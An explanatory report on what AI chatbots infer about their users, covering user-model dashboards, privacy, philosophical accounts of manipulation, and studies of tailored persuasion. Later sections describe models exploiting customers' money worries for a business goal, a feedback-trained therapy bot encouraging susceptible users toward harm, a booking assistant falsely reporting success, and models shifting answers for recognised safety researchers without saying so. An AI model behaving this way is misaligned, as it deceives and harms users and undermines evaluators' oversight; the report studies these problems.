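The camper's panel may also have misread the model's activations, which may not have represented her as a man. She could check this roughly by pinning the value the panel already shows. If the model had already assumed she was a man, its answer should change less than when she pins the opposite value.

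### What accuracy does to trust

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had modelled them. One trusted it more when the panel was right because "it had a correct opinion on me". This is a problem for using dashboards to guard against influence, because an accurate picture of a client makes an adviser better at both helping and exploiting him, and the display would raise the client's trust in either case. Participants often trusted the chatbot less after discovering biased answers. But the study didn't measure whether the advice was any good, so it doesn't show whether people trusted the chatbot when they should have.

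*Neural Transparency* (2025) also found that a display significantly increased people's trust but didn't change how they revised the chatbots they were designing. Participants wrote instructions for their chatbots, and the display used the model's activations to predict the personality that the instructions would produce. They had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the study could analyse, so they had something to learn from the display.

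A better measure is whether people can predict what the chatbot will do. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* tested this in a randomised study with 246 people. They read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how it would behave, then talked to it and judged its behaviour. Some had no display, some had a fixed chart and some had a chart that changed after every turn. The charts covered six traits of the chatbot, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The software calculated each score as

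$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $a$ is the list of activations at the end of the user's message and $v$ is the direction for the trait. The score measures how far the activations extend along that direction, and it is available before the chatbot starts to answer.

People with either chart predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour better than people without one, by about a third of a standard deviation. The live chart worked better than the fixed one, and the charts also made people less overconfident. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary users can learn something from internal readings. But these charts describe the chatbot, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test with a display of what it assumes about the user. In such a test, participants would have to predict how the chatbot's answer would differ for someone else.

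### What later tools and products show

No commercial chatbot appears to offer anything like TalkTuner. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveys interfaces to the internals of neural networks and finds that most are for expert auditors and few are for lay users. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets beginners copy activations from one prompt into another to see what changes. The tool teaches how language models work but doesn't show what a chatbot assumes about its user. A study with 61 non-experts compared it with an existing teaching tool, but the results on how much they learned were inconclusive.

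Several product features resemble these dashboards. ChatGPT, for instance, lets users read and delete the notes it keeps about them, though these notes don't show what the model assumed while writing a particular answer. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a study of these notes, found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked and that 52% contained psychological insights about the user, according to Blaze Media's *ChatGPT is building massive psychological profiles of its users*. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, according to an account quoted in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026).

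Users can also ask a chatbot directly what it assumes about them. In The Indian Express' *Four prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you*, a columnist asked ChatGPT and Gemini for everything they had inferred about him that he had never stated. They correctly identified his income level, partly from questions about repairing a German car and a contract he had drafted for a nanny. They also described him as "addicted to the illusion of control" because he had once asked how long a sourdough loaf takes to cool. Like other guesses made on request, these are poor evidence of what the chatbots assumed about him in earlier answers.

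Proton, a privacy software company, uses the same idea as a warning. In its free tool, AI Paper Trail, a language model reads a user's exported chats and writes a profile of them. TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool* reports that the tool described the reviewer as "easy" to profile and worth a four-figure sum to advertisers, but invented the section on family.

| Display | What the software reads | What the user sees |
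|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Activations during the chat | Four traits that the model seems to assign to the user |
| *Surfacing Neural Activations* | Activations during the chat | Six traits of the chatbot |
| ChatGPT's memory page | Saved notes | What the product has stored about the user |
| A chatbot asked for its inferences | Current and past messages | Guesses written on request |
| Proton's AI Paper Trail | Exported chats | Another model's guesses about the user |

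Only TalkTuner's panel could reveal an unstated assumption about the user while the chatbot is answering.

### Who should see the readings

Viégas and Wattenberg argue that everyone should have access to the dashboard. They compare it to the screen in a Tesla, which shows drivers what the car has detected on the road so that they can judge when to rely on it. They also expect public access to help with regulation. They argue that speed limits work because cars have speedometers, and that society will find it hard to agree on limits for AI systems without some view of their internal processes.

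Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, wrote about the dashboard in a 2025 essay for *The Atlantic*. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*, he asks a model with the dashboard to suggest a baby-shower gift. The dashboard shows him as young, female and middle-class, and the model suggests nappies and wipes. When he adds that the party is on the Upper East Side of Manhattan, the class reading rises and the model suggests Gucci and Cartier. He then says that the baby is his boss's and that he will take the subway from the factory where he works. The readings switch to working-class and male, and the model suggests a blanket or a thank-you note.

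The example shows the readings and the advice changing together, but not that one caused the other, because the new facts would change a sensible person's suggestions too. Zittrain's argument doesn't depend on this example. He argues that if nobody can see how a model stereotypes people, we can only accept or reject its behaviour as a whole. He wants "users or their proxies" to be able to see the differences in how it treats people. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) quotes him as saying we could demand that companies share what their models "believe" about us and let us correct it.

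The phrase "or their proxies" matters because users are badly placed to do some of this work. A woman focused on deciding what to do with her savings may not notice a bar moving at the edge of the screen, and she sees only her own conversation. An outside auditor can ask a model the same question under hundreds of different assumptions about the user and look for a pattern, but for a closed model, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation. According to Weaver, participants at a 2025 Harvard workshop urged the use of real conversations. That would make the audit more realistic, but the auditor would be reading people's private chats.

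An automatic monitor could check every reply and interrupt only when something looked wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a dashboard might display warnings when safety-relevant features become active, and Viégas and Wattenberg write that a sudden shift in a reading may be worth pointing out to the user. But most of the monitor's alarms could be false. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations contain improper tailoring, and that the monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false, and users would soon learn to dismiss them.

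*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns users when a reply seems manipulative. A notice names the type of pressure and explains in a sentence how it works. Users can then open the reply to see the suspicious wording highlighted, along with a possible hidden incentive behind it. They can check this evidence for themselves, unlike a bar labelled "anxious: 80%". But the interface marks only the text of replies, where skilful tailoring may not be visible.

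It would be sensible for a monitor to select conversations, an auditor to test whether the chatbot's assumption about the user changed its answer, and users to see the readings on request. Users should keep that access even if they seldom use it, because a company with sole control of the monitor can choose not to disclose its findings. It remains unclear whether readings of separate traits can reveal manipulation at all, and answering that depends on comparing the chatbot's answers.

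### Privacy and profiling

Five of TalkTuner's 19 users were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven raised concerns about privacy. Three worried about targeted advertising. Another pointed out that without the dashboard, users wouldn't know how much the chatbot had inferred. One user said that if the user model was always there, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

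The display can also hurt people. One man imagined someone whose friends tease him for being feminine and who then finds that a chatbot has classified him as female. Another participant thought that a poor user might not enjoy having to set her own status to "low". Viégas and Wattenberg propose asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind. For someone guarding against influence, though, the unkind readings may be the most important. A client may not like being labelled "easily frightened", but he would want to know if his financial adviser was acting on that label.

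A more serious danger is that the company itself could use the readout. During an ordinary chat, whatever the model infers about someone's income is spread across thousands of numbers that nobody looks at. A probe turns that inference into a label that a company can store, sell or use to set a price. Zittrain imagines a car dealer's AI assistant that has inferred how much a customer is willing to spend. The dealer could also steer the model to treat the customer as high-status. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this kind of steering raised the prices of the cars the model recommended.

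Companies can already do much of this profiling without probes, as Proton's tool demonstrates, so keeping internal readings secret would give users little protection. Probes would let companies profile users continuously and with less computation, because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. Advertising gives companies a commercial motive to do this. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reported in 2026, in *Тайните на чатботовете*, that OpenAI already shows advertisements in ChatGPT and that Google is considering them for Gemini.

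American privacy law is poorly suited to the inferences chatbots make about users. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* explains that state laws and federal proposals generally assume that harm comes from collecting, storing or disclosing identifiable information, and that people can anticipate how companies will use what they reveal. But someone who asks a chatbot about repairing a car would not think she had disclosed financial data, even if the chatbot infers something about her finances from the question.

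A company could reduce the risk by showing the readings only while the chat is open and not storing them. But then an auditor investigating a complaint months later would have no readings. If the user instead held the only copy, she could hand it over when she wanted someone to look into the advice she got.

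## When fitting an argument to a listener becomes improper influence

Good advisers adapt what they say to what they think about the listener. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a frightened child than to a colleague, and a teacher tries another explanation when the first one fails. So an inspector who proves that an adviser adapted its argument to a client hasn't shown that it did anything improper. She also needs a way to tell which adaptations are improper, and there is no agreed test for this.

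### One question, two listeners

The proposals are easiest to test on a question that isn't about the person asking it. Suppose two people ask an AI adviser how much weight to give people in the distant future compared with people alive today. Ruth is a retired schoolteacher who goes to church and worries about her grandchildren. Colin is an actuary with no children who likes figures and prides himself on being hard to fool. Ruth, Colin and the adviser's answers are fictional.

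Thoughtful people disagree about this question. Someone's pain doesn't seem to matter less because of when they were born. But many people think we owe more to those close to us, and we know little about what people in 500 years will need or whether anything we do will affect them. A fair answer would give both sides to both listeners. The table shows five ways the adviser might instead vary its answer.

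| What changes | For Ruth | For Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and length | Two short paragraphs about "people not yet born" | A full page that uses "discount rate" without explaining it |
| Examples | A parish planting oaks that its members will never see full-grown | A pension fund with payments due in 60 years |
| Facts selected | Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years | At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 145 deaths in 500 years |
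| Emotional appeal | "Imagine your granddaughter's granddaughter falling ill" | "Careful thinkers like you don't let sentiment decide" |
| Conclusion | Future people count as much as we do | Future people count for very little |

The changes in vocabulary and length are probably harmless, since they help each listener follow the reasoning. The examples are more of a concern, because each one already favours the conclusion in its column. A pension fund routinely discounts future payments, while a parish that plants oaks expects no return.

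Both selected facts are true. The figure in Colin's column comes from $1.01^{500} \approx 145$, which uses a rate of 1% but gives no reason to apply any such rate to human lives. Colin does sums like this every day and may not notice that the adviser assumed the rate.

The most suspicious change is that the adviser gave Ruth and Colin different conclusions. If the question has one right answer, the adviser misled at least one of them. Even if the answer depends on the asker's values, it doesn't depend on how easily she worries. The adviser could also do wrong while giving both the same conclusion, if it frightened Ruth and flattered Colin to persuade them that future people count fully.

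### Influence that the listener can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily detect it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The weakness may be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or particular to one person, such as Ruth's worry about her family. Rational persuasion, by contrast, means openly offering reasons that the listener can evaluate.

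This fits the remark about Ruth's granddaughter's granddaughter. But Ruth can't see that the adviser shortened its answer for her either. When the adviser is a language model, nearly every adaptation is covert, so whether one is improper depends almost entirely on what counts as exploiting a weakness. It helps somewhat to ask, as Susser and colleagues do about nudges (changes to how a choice is presented), whether the adaptation exploits a weakness or tries to correct it. An adviser that noticed Ruth's worry and warned her that vivid images can make remote dangers seem more likely would be correcting a weakness. Colin's case is harder to classify, because a liking for figures is usually a strength.

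Open influence can also be improper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples of manipulation that the target can hardly miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to hide the influence. But awareness doesn't always protect people. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's stock-picking experiment (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026), participants noticed that an AI system had fitted its arguments to them and still moved towards its recommendation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but sometimes counterproductive proxy for manipulation.

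Some definitions also require a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. Under that definition, if a developer openly said that its adviser was meant to make people care about the future, frightening Ruth for that purpose would not count as manipulation, however frightened she became.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation most deeply harms people's autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy has to be shown by evidence. If that is right, an inspector would not have to prove that Ruth lost autonomy to conclude that the adviser manipulated her.

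### Reasons used as levers

Another approach judges influence by its effect on the listener's reasoning. In the strictest version, manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition is too narrow. Ruth reads and thinks about every sentence of her answer, so nothing the adviser wrote would count as manipulation under it.

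A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body aren't obviously manipulative, even for people who already know the facts. Nor are appeals to the Golden Rule, which involve imagining ourselves on the receiving end of our own actions. If the adviser asked Colin to imagine living beside a leaking waste store in 500 years, it would be appealing to his feelings, but this might be the best way to get him to take the question seriously.

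Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that makes a person's mental states fall short of the standards for them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and an emotion should suit the situation. The standard for attention explains what is wrong with giving Ruth and Colin each only half the relevant facts. The standard for emotion is harder to apply, because how much distress suits an illness 500 years away depends on how much future people matter. An inspector would have to answer Ruth's question before judging whether the adviser had upset her too much.

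The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one. Michael Klenk's account doesn't require any intention to mislead. He says a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to that person. His account suits language models well, because an adviser trained only to win agreement could meet his condition even if nobody had planned for it to frighten anyone.

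### Incentive, intent and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find that each is hard to build into a definition.

An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward during training. If training rewards answers that users like, the adviser has an incentive both to tell Colin that he is a careful thinker and to explain things clearly. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never act on an incentive, and that an untrained system with random weights could, in principle, manipulate someone by accident.

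Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious, and it separates systematic patterns from flukes. Testing for intent usually requires knowing what the system expects its actions to do. They suggest that interpretability, the study of a network's internals, might help.

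But intending to change someone's mind isn't wrong in itself. One of their examples is a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It exists to change what pupils believe and would be useless if it didn't. Nor does a lack of intent make influence proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells the most. It could end up with tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation built into a system's goals from manipulation that emerges as the system interacts with people.

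To judge whether an argument harmed a listener, we have to compare how she fares with how she would have fared without it. For Ruth, the alternative might be a balanced answer, no answer or a talk with her vicar, and whether we find harm could depend on which one we choose. Her own welfare is also a poor measure here, because if fear leads her to give money to projects that protect future people, she may lose a little while they gain a lot.

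*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates process harm, which manipulation always causes by undermining a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation changes her beliefs or behaviour to her disadvantage. Ruth could suffer process harm without outcome harm. The paper also notes that the European Union's AI Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A one-sided answer about future generations would probably fall outside that ban.

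### What a fully informed listener would endorse

Choi and colleagues propose, as a simpler rule of thumb, that a model's personalisation of its behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. They offer this rule because training on human approval rewards a model both for serving users well and for exploiting gaps in their judgement.

The rule gives sensible results for much of the table. Ruth would probably be glad of the shorter answer. Colin would be annoyed to learn that the adviser had left out the case for future people because it expected him to dislike that argument.

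However, "fully informed" is ambiguous. If it includes knowing the right answer to the question, nobody can apply the rule to Ruth and Colin. If it covers only how the adviser chose its words, some people will knowingly endorse bad treatment. Colin might say that he enjoys flattery and wants more of it. People may also reject help that served them well. Ruth could resent the shorter answer if she learned that the adviser had assumed she had little education.

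Endorsement is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how they want a system to influence them and afterwards whether they approve of the change. But if the argument has changed what Ruth cares about, it may also have caused her later approval. In the interviews behind *AI and My Values* (2026), people who could see an AI system's reasoning still couldn't tell whether the system served their interests or some hidden objective. Real users with more information therefore only roughly approximate the fully informed user in the rule.

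Adapting an answer to a listener is legitimate when the changes help answer the question and the listener would endorse them if fully informed. Tailored influence changes an argument to exploit traits of the listener that have no bearing on the question. Some changes fit neither description, such as giving a football fan a football analogy that doesn't make the answer any clearer but doesn't exploit the fan either.

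### Hard cases

Suppose the adviser infers that Ruth is a Christian and tells her that people hold the earth in trust for future generations. Suppose the underlying argument, that we shouldn't ruin what others will need, is also sound. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work the encyclopedia also covers, would bar persuaders from using reasons they don't accept themselves. That would rule out an atheist preaching stewardship to Ruth, but it's unclear how the rule applies to a language model, which may not accept any reasons at all.

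A more useful question is what Ruth's faith adds to the argument. If she wants her faith to guide her on such questions, stewardship is a reason for her, and one she can dispute. A fair adviser would then also mention religious ideas that point the other way, such as the gospel's advice to take no thought for tomorrow. If the religious language adds no reason and only makes the adviser sound like a fellow believer, the adviser gains her trust without earning it. *AI and My Values* warns that a system can mirror a person's values perfectly and still act against that person's interests.

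When a user asks about their own life, their personal traits can be relevant to the answer. Suppose Colin asks whether he should leave his job to work on preventing disasters that may be centuries away. His savings, temperament and pride all bear on the question, and an adviser that ignored them would advise him badly. The condition about irrelevant traits therefore can't rule out using them.

An AI adviser that knows a man is proud can use his pride in two ways when he is considering a job. It can tell him that he might find it hard to take orders from younger colleagues, which makes his pride part of the argument and lets him disagree. Or it can tell him that few people have the courage for such work, which plays on his pride without mentioning it and would lose its force if the adviser explained why it had said so. Asking whether the adviser could state the trait openly is a good but imperfect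 test, because tactful advisers also leave things unsaid.

A sound argument can also be chosen for a bad reason. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to keep you from flying. The adviser might likewise have several sound arguments about future people and pick the one most likely to win Colin over. A teacher also picks the explanation most likely to work, but she is trying to help the pupil understand, while this adviser is trying to get Colin to agree.

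An adviser that aims to help Colin understand will tell him that the 1% rate is an assumption, even though knowing this would make him less sure, while one that aims to get him to agree will leave it out. Colin may still be right to accept the argument, since the adviser's aim doesn't make it unsound. The fault is in how the adviser chose the argument, which is seldom clear from a single transcript.

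### From "shaped the argument" to "manipulated her"

If an inspector finds that the adviser represented Ruth as anxious and mentioned her granddaughter's granddaughter for that reason, the inspector can't yet conclude that this was tailored influence. The full argument for that conclusion needs six premises.

| Premise | Can inspecting the model support it? | Does it need a moral judgement? |
|---|---|---|
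| 1. The adviser represented Ruth as anxious. | Yes | No |
| 2. This representation changed the argument. | Yes | No |
| 3. The change affected the case for the conclusion, not just how easy it was to follow. | Only by supplying a second answer to compare | Sometimes |
| 4. Ruth's anxiety has no bearing on the question. | No | Yes |
| 5. The change exploits her anxiety instead of helping her see a reason. | Partly | Yes |
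| 6. Ruth wouldn't endorse the change if fully informed. | No | Yes |

Premises 1 and 2 concern whether the model encodes a trait of the user and whether that encoding affects its answer. If premise 2 is false, the accusation fails, even if a probe clearly detects a representation of the user as anxious.

Anyone can check premise 3 by comparing the answers with and without the assumption, though it may take some thought to see that an example like the pension fund is part of the argument. Premise 4 is easy to accept for the question about future people, but it would be false for many questions about Ruth's own life. Measuring the network can't determine whether premise 4 is true, because that depends on what counts as a reason for the answer.

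Premise 5 is partly a matter of fact. If the adviser frightens anxious users towards whichever conclusion it is defending, it is probably using their fear to sway them. Signs inside the network that it had planned this effect would strengthen the case. Even so, imagining a sick descendant can help someone grasp what is at stake, and someone has to judge whether it did so here. For premise 6, the inspector could ask Ruth, but her answer would be only partial evidence.

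If all six premises hold, the argument is tailored influence, and most people would call it manipulative. That doesn't settle whether the adviser acted wrongly, all things considered. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which seems justified. A developer who believed billions of future lives were at stake might claim the same justification for frightening Ruth, but it depends on how much those lives should count, which is the question Ruth had asked.

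## What models do with what they infer, and how much tailoring persuades

Anyone who suspects a model of tailoring its arguments to its users needs to know how readily models do this and whether it changes what people believe. There is good evidence that models answer differently depending on who asks, but weaker and partly conflicting evidence that this makes them more persuasive.

### Models that recognise the user

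In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that language models tended to repeat their users' opinions and were more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seemed less educated. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, count this work as some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to sycophancy, but add that nobody knows how much comes from that training and how much from pretraining. The 2022 models are out of date, but sycophancy persists; Chen, Ying and colleagues traced it to particular attention heads in 2026.

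In studies of sycophancy, users usually reveal what they would like to hear. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested something less obvious, which is whether a model's answers change because it recognises the person asking. They call this user awareness. They ran Claude inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which puts the user's email address into the model's input, and they added a memory file with the user's name and job. They used 280 identities, 70 from each of four groups:

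- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people at the same organisations
- celebrities outside AI, such as actors and footballers
- invented members of the American public

The four tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. In another, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question without trying it. It also graded other AI answers from 1 to 10 and responded to possibly harmful requests, such as one for instructions on creating a convincing hoax for educational purposes. Every identity got the same 100 or so items per task, and the researchers compared each identity's average with that of the general public.

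With the well-known AI people, Claude's stated confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimate of its chances on hard questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These differences are too small to notice in a conversation.

Some individuals produced much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's stated confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

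The 5-point fall is far outside the normal variation between users. With 100 questions per person, sampling noise alone gives the averages a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, and lasting differences between ordinary users add about 0.44. Together these come to

$$\sqrt{0.45^2 + 0.44^2} \approx 0.63$$

so Askell's result is nearly eight standard deviations from the average. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities, but they took all of the top five places for overall change and eight of the top ten. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller changes in the same direction, so part of the effect seems to come from the employer and part from the name. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results imply nothing about the people named, and they found no sign that any of them had sought special treatment.

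The effect isn't limited to Claude. The researchers compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of the models, and the drop remained significant in 16 after correcting for the number of tests. No model shifted significantly the other way. The identities with the largest effect vary by model. When the researchers tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the largest change was for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and Askell ranked 45th.

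### Changes that the reasoning doesn't mention

A developer could often have caught such effects in some earlier models by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. In the latest GPT and Claude models, the rate was below 3%, although their answers still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

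The researchers could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which may leave such remarks out. When they switched reasoning off, Askell's effect on stated confidence stayed at about 5 points, so written reasoning can't be its main cause. This is a good argument for looking at activations instead. Zhong and colleagues didn't do so, and it is unknown whether a probe would pick up what the reasoning leaves out.

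Zhong and colleagues don't regard the effects as obviously harmful in the situations they tested. It isn't clear which users got the better answers. Claude may be overconfident with ordinary people and closer to the truth with safety researchers, or the reverse. They worry about where this could lead, for instance to a model that hides its abilities from evaluators or manipulates powerful people. They also point out that many safety tests use made-up names and companies, so these tests would miss behaviour that depends on recognising a real person.

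Part of the effect may be easy to remove. Three of the four detailed marking schemes that the researchers gave Claude closed the gap in grades between users, though the longest one didn't. This method is harder to apply to advice, because there is seldom a marking scheme for a good argument.

### When a business sets the goal

In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the model had no goal that it could serve by treating people differently. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models such a goal in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They ran 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations, such as an airline customer choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, then used the system prompt to make it promote the other option.

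Each customer also mentioned a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or said the opposite. Without a goal, the model in the airline example recommended the refund all 20 times. With a goal, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher, which was worth $270 less than the refund.

The researchers measured targeting by comparing two increases:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

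Here $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. Suppose a goal raises this share from 5% to 30% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 17% for customers who aren't. Then $\tau$ is 25 minus 15, or 10 percentage points. The subtraction matters because a pushy assistant will also use the fact that a customer is rich.

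Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. In the nine open models, $\tau$ was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. Whether the customer had anyone to talk to made no difference, and the models exploited lack of knowledge slightly less than knowledge.

Newer models vary in how much they target users. The newest Gemini model had some of the largest effects, 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money. GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less often than it used their absence, and GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Greater ability therefore doesn't have to lead to targeting, and developers can probably train it away.

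In these conversations, customers state the difficulty outright, so the models don't have to infer it. The experiment is strong evidence that models with a goal will use a weakness against someone, but it doesn't show that they would do so with a weakness they had only inferred. All the situations were invented, with a single reply and two options. The labels came from two language models that agreed only moderately about which replies were exploitative. When the two did agree, their label nearly always matched that of human annotators.

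Some of this tailoring is visible in the text. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish exploitative from ordinary sales talk, on test sets where guessing scores 50%. The better classifier was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also had the customer's message. Any method for detecting exploitation from activations should have to beat this text-only baseline. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training, and reading the user model might help most with those.

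The assistant still targeted poorer customers when it was told to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. In the open models, the share of replies that promoted the goal fell from 54% to 26%, but $\tau$ for money stayed at about 10 points. One reply looked like a balanced comparison of costs until its last lines, which suggested financing that would commit the customer to the promoted option.

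### How training can produce targeting

A model can also learn to target people without being told to. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training, and trained it further on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. After each round, an algorithm made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely.

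In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few approved of encouragement. Even when those few made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sensible advice 20% of the time, while for everyone else the figures are 10% and 80%.

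| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.788 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.802 |

Targeting susceptible users gets the highest score, however few of them there are, provided that the model can distinguish them from other users. In the experiment it could, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target them when their descriptions left this out.

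The usual safeguards did poorly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. When trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

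When the researchers let the therapy model write private reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Someone reading this reasoning would have learned that the model was treating these users differently, but would have got a misleading explanation of why.

The main weakness of this work is that another language model played the users. Real people with the same vulnerabilities might be harder to identify or might reward encouragement less consistently. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are now old too. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with real users, which would raise ethical problems.

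If the result holds in practice, an inspector should look for whatever in the activations separates susceptible users from other users. Averaging results over all users would hide the targeting, since 98 out of 100 would get good advice.

### Does knowing the listener help?

A model can exploit a person's traits without persuading them. In experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their minds or behaviour. According to Jiang and colleagues, the experiments had 10,101 participants and showed that how often a model uses these tactics doesn't reliably predict whether they work.

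*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that personal data make a model more persuasive. People debated political topics with either a human or GPT-4, and in some debates GPT-4 received demographic information about its opponent. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the humans when it had this information and about as persuasive when it didn't. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each of these two comparisons.

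But both comparisons are with human debaters. GPT-4 could beat humans in one and only match them in the other even if the data made little difference to its performance. Measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it.

The meta-analysis doesn't resolve this, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved personal data, and that one came from Salvi and colleagues. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, it finds no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans.

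Studies of single messages also disagree. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages a language model wrote to suit the reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political microtargeting, which fits a political message to data about its recipient, was little more persuasive than a generic message from the same kind of model.

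### The largest test of personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger experiment. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most of them talked with one of 19 language models that was trying to win them over on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

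- They put the person's initial rating, and the person's own explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information plus age, gender, education, politics and similar details.
- They trained a second model to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would persuade a given person most, and sent that reply.

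On average, personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any study. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

Other changes increased persuasion more than tailoring did. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message added about 3 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

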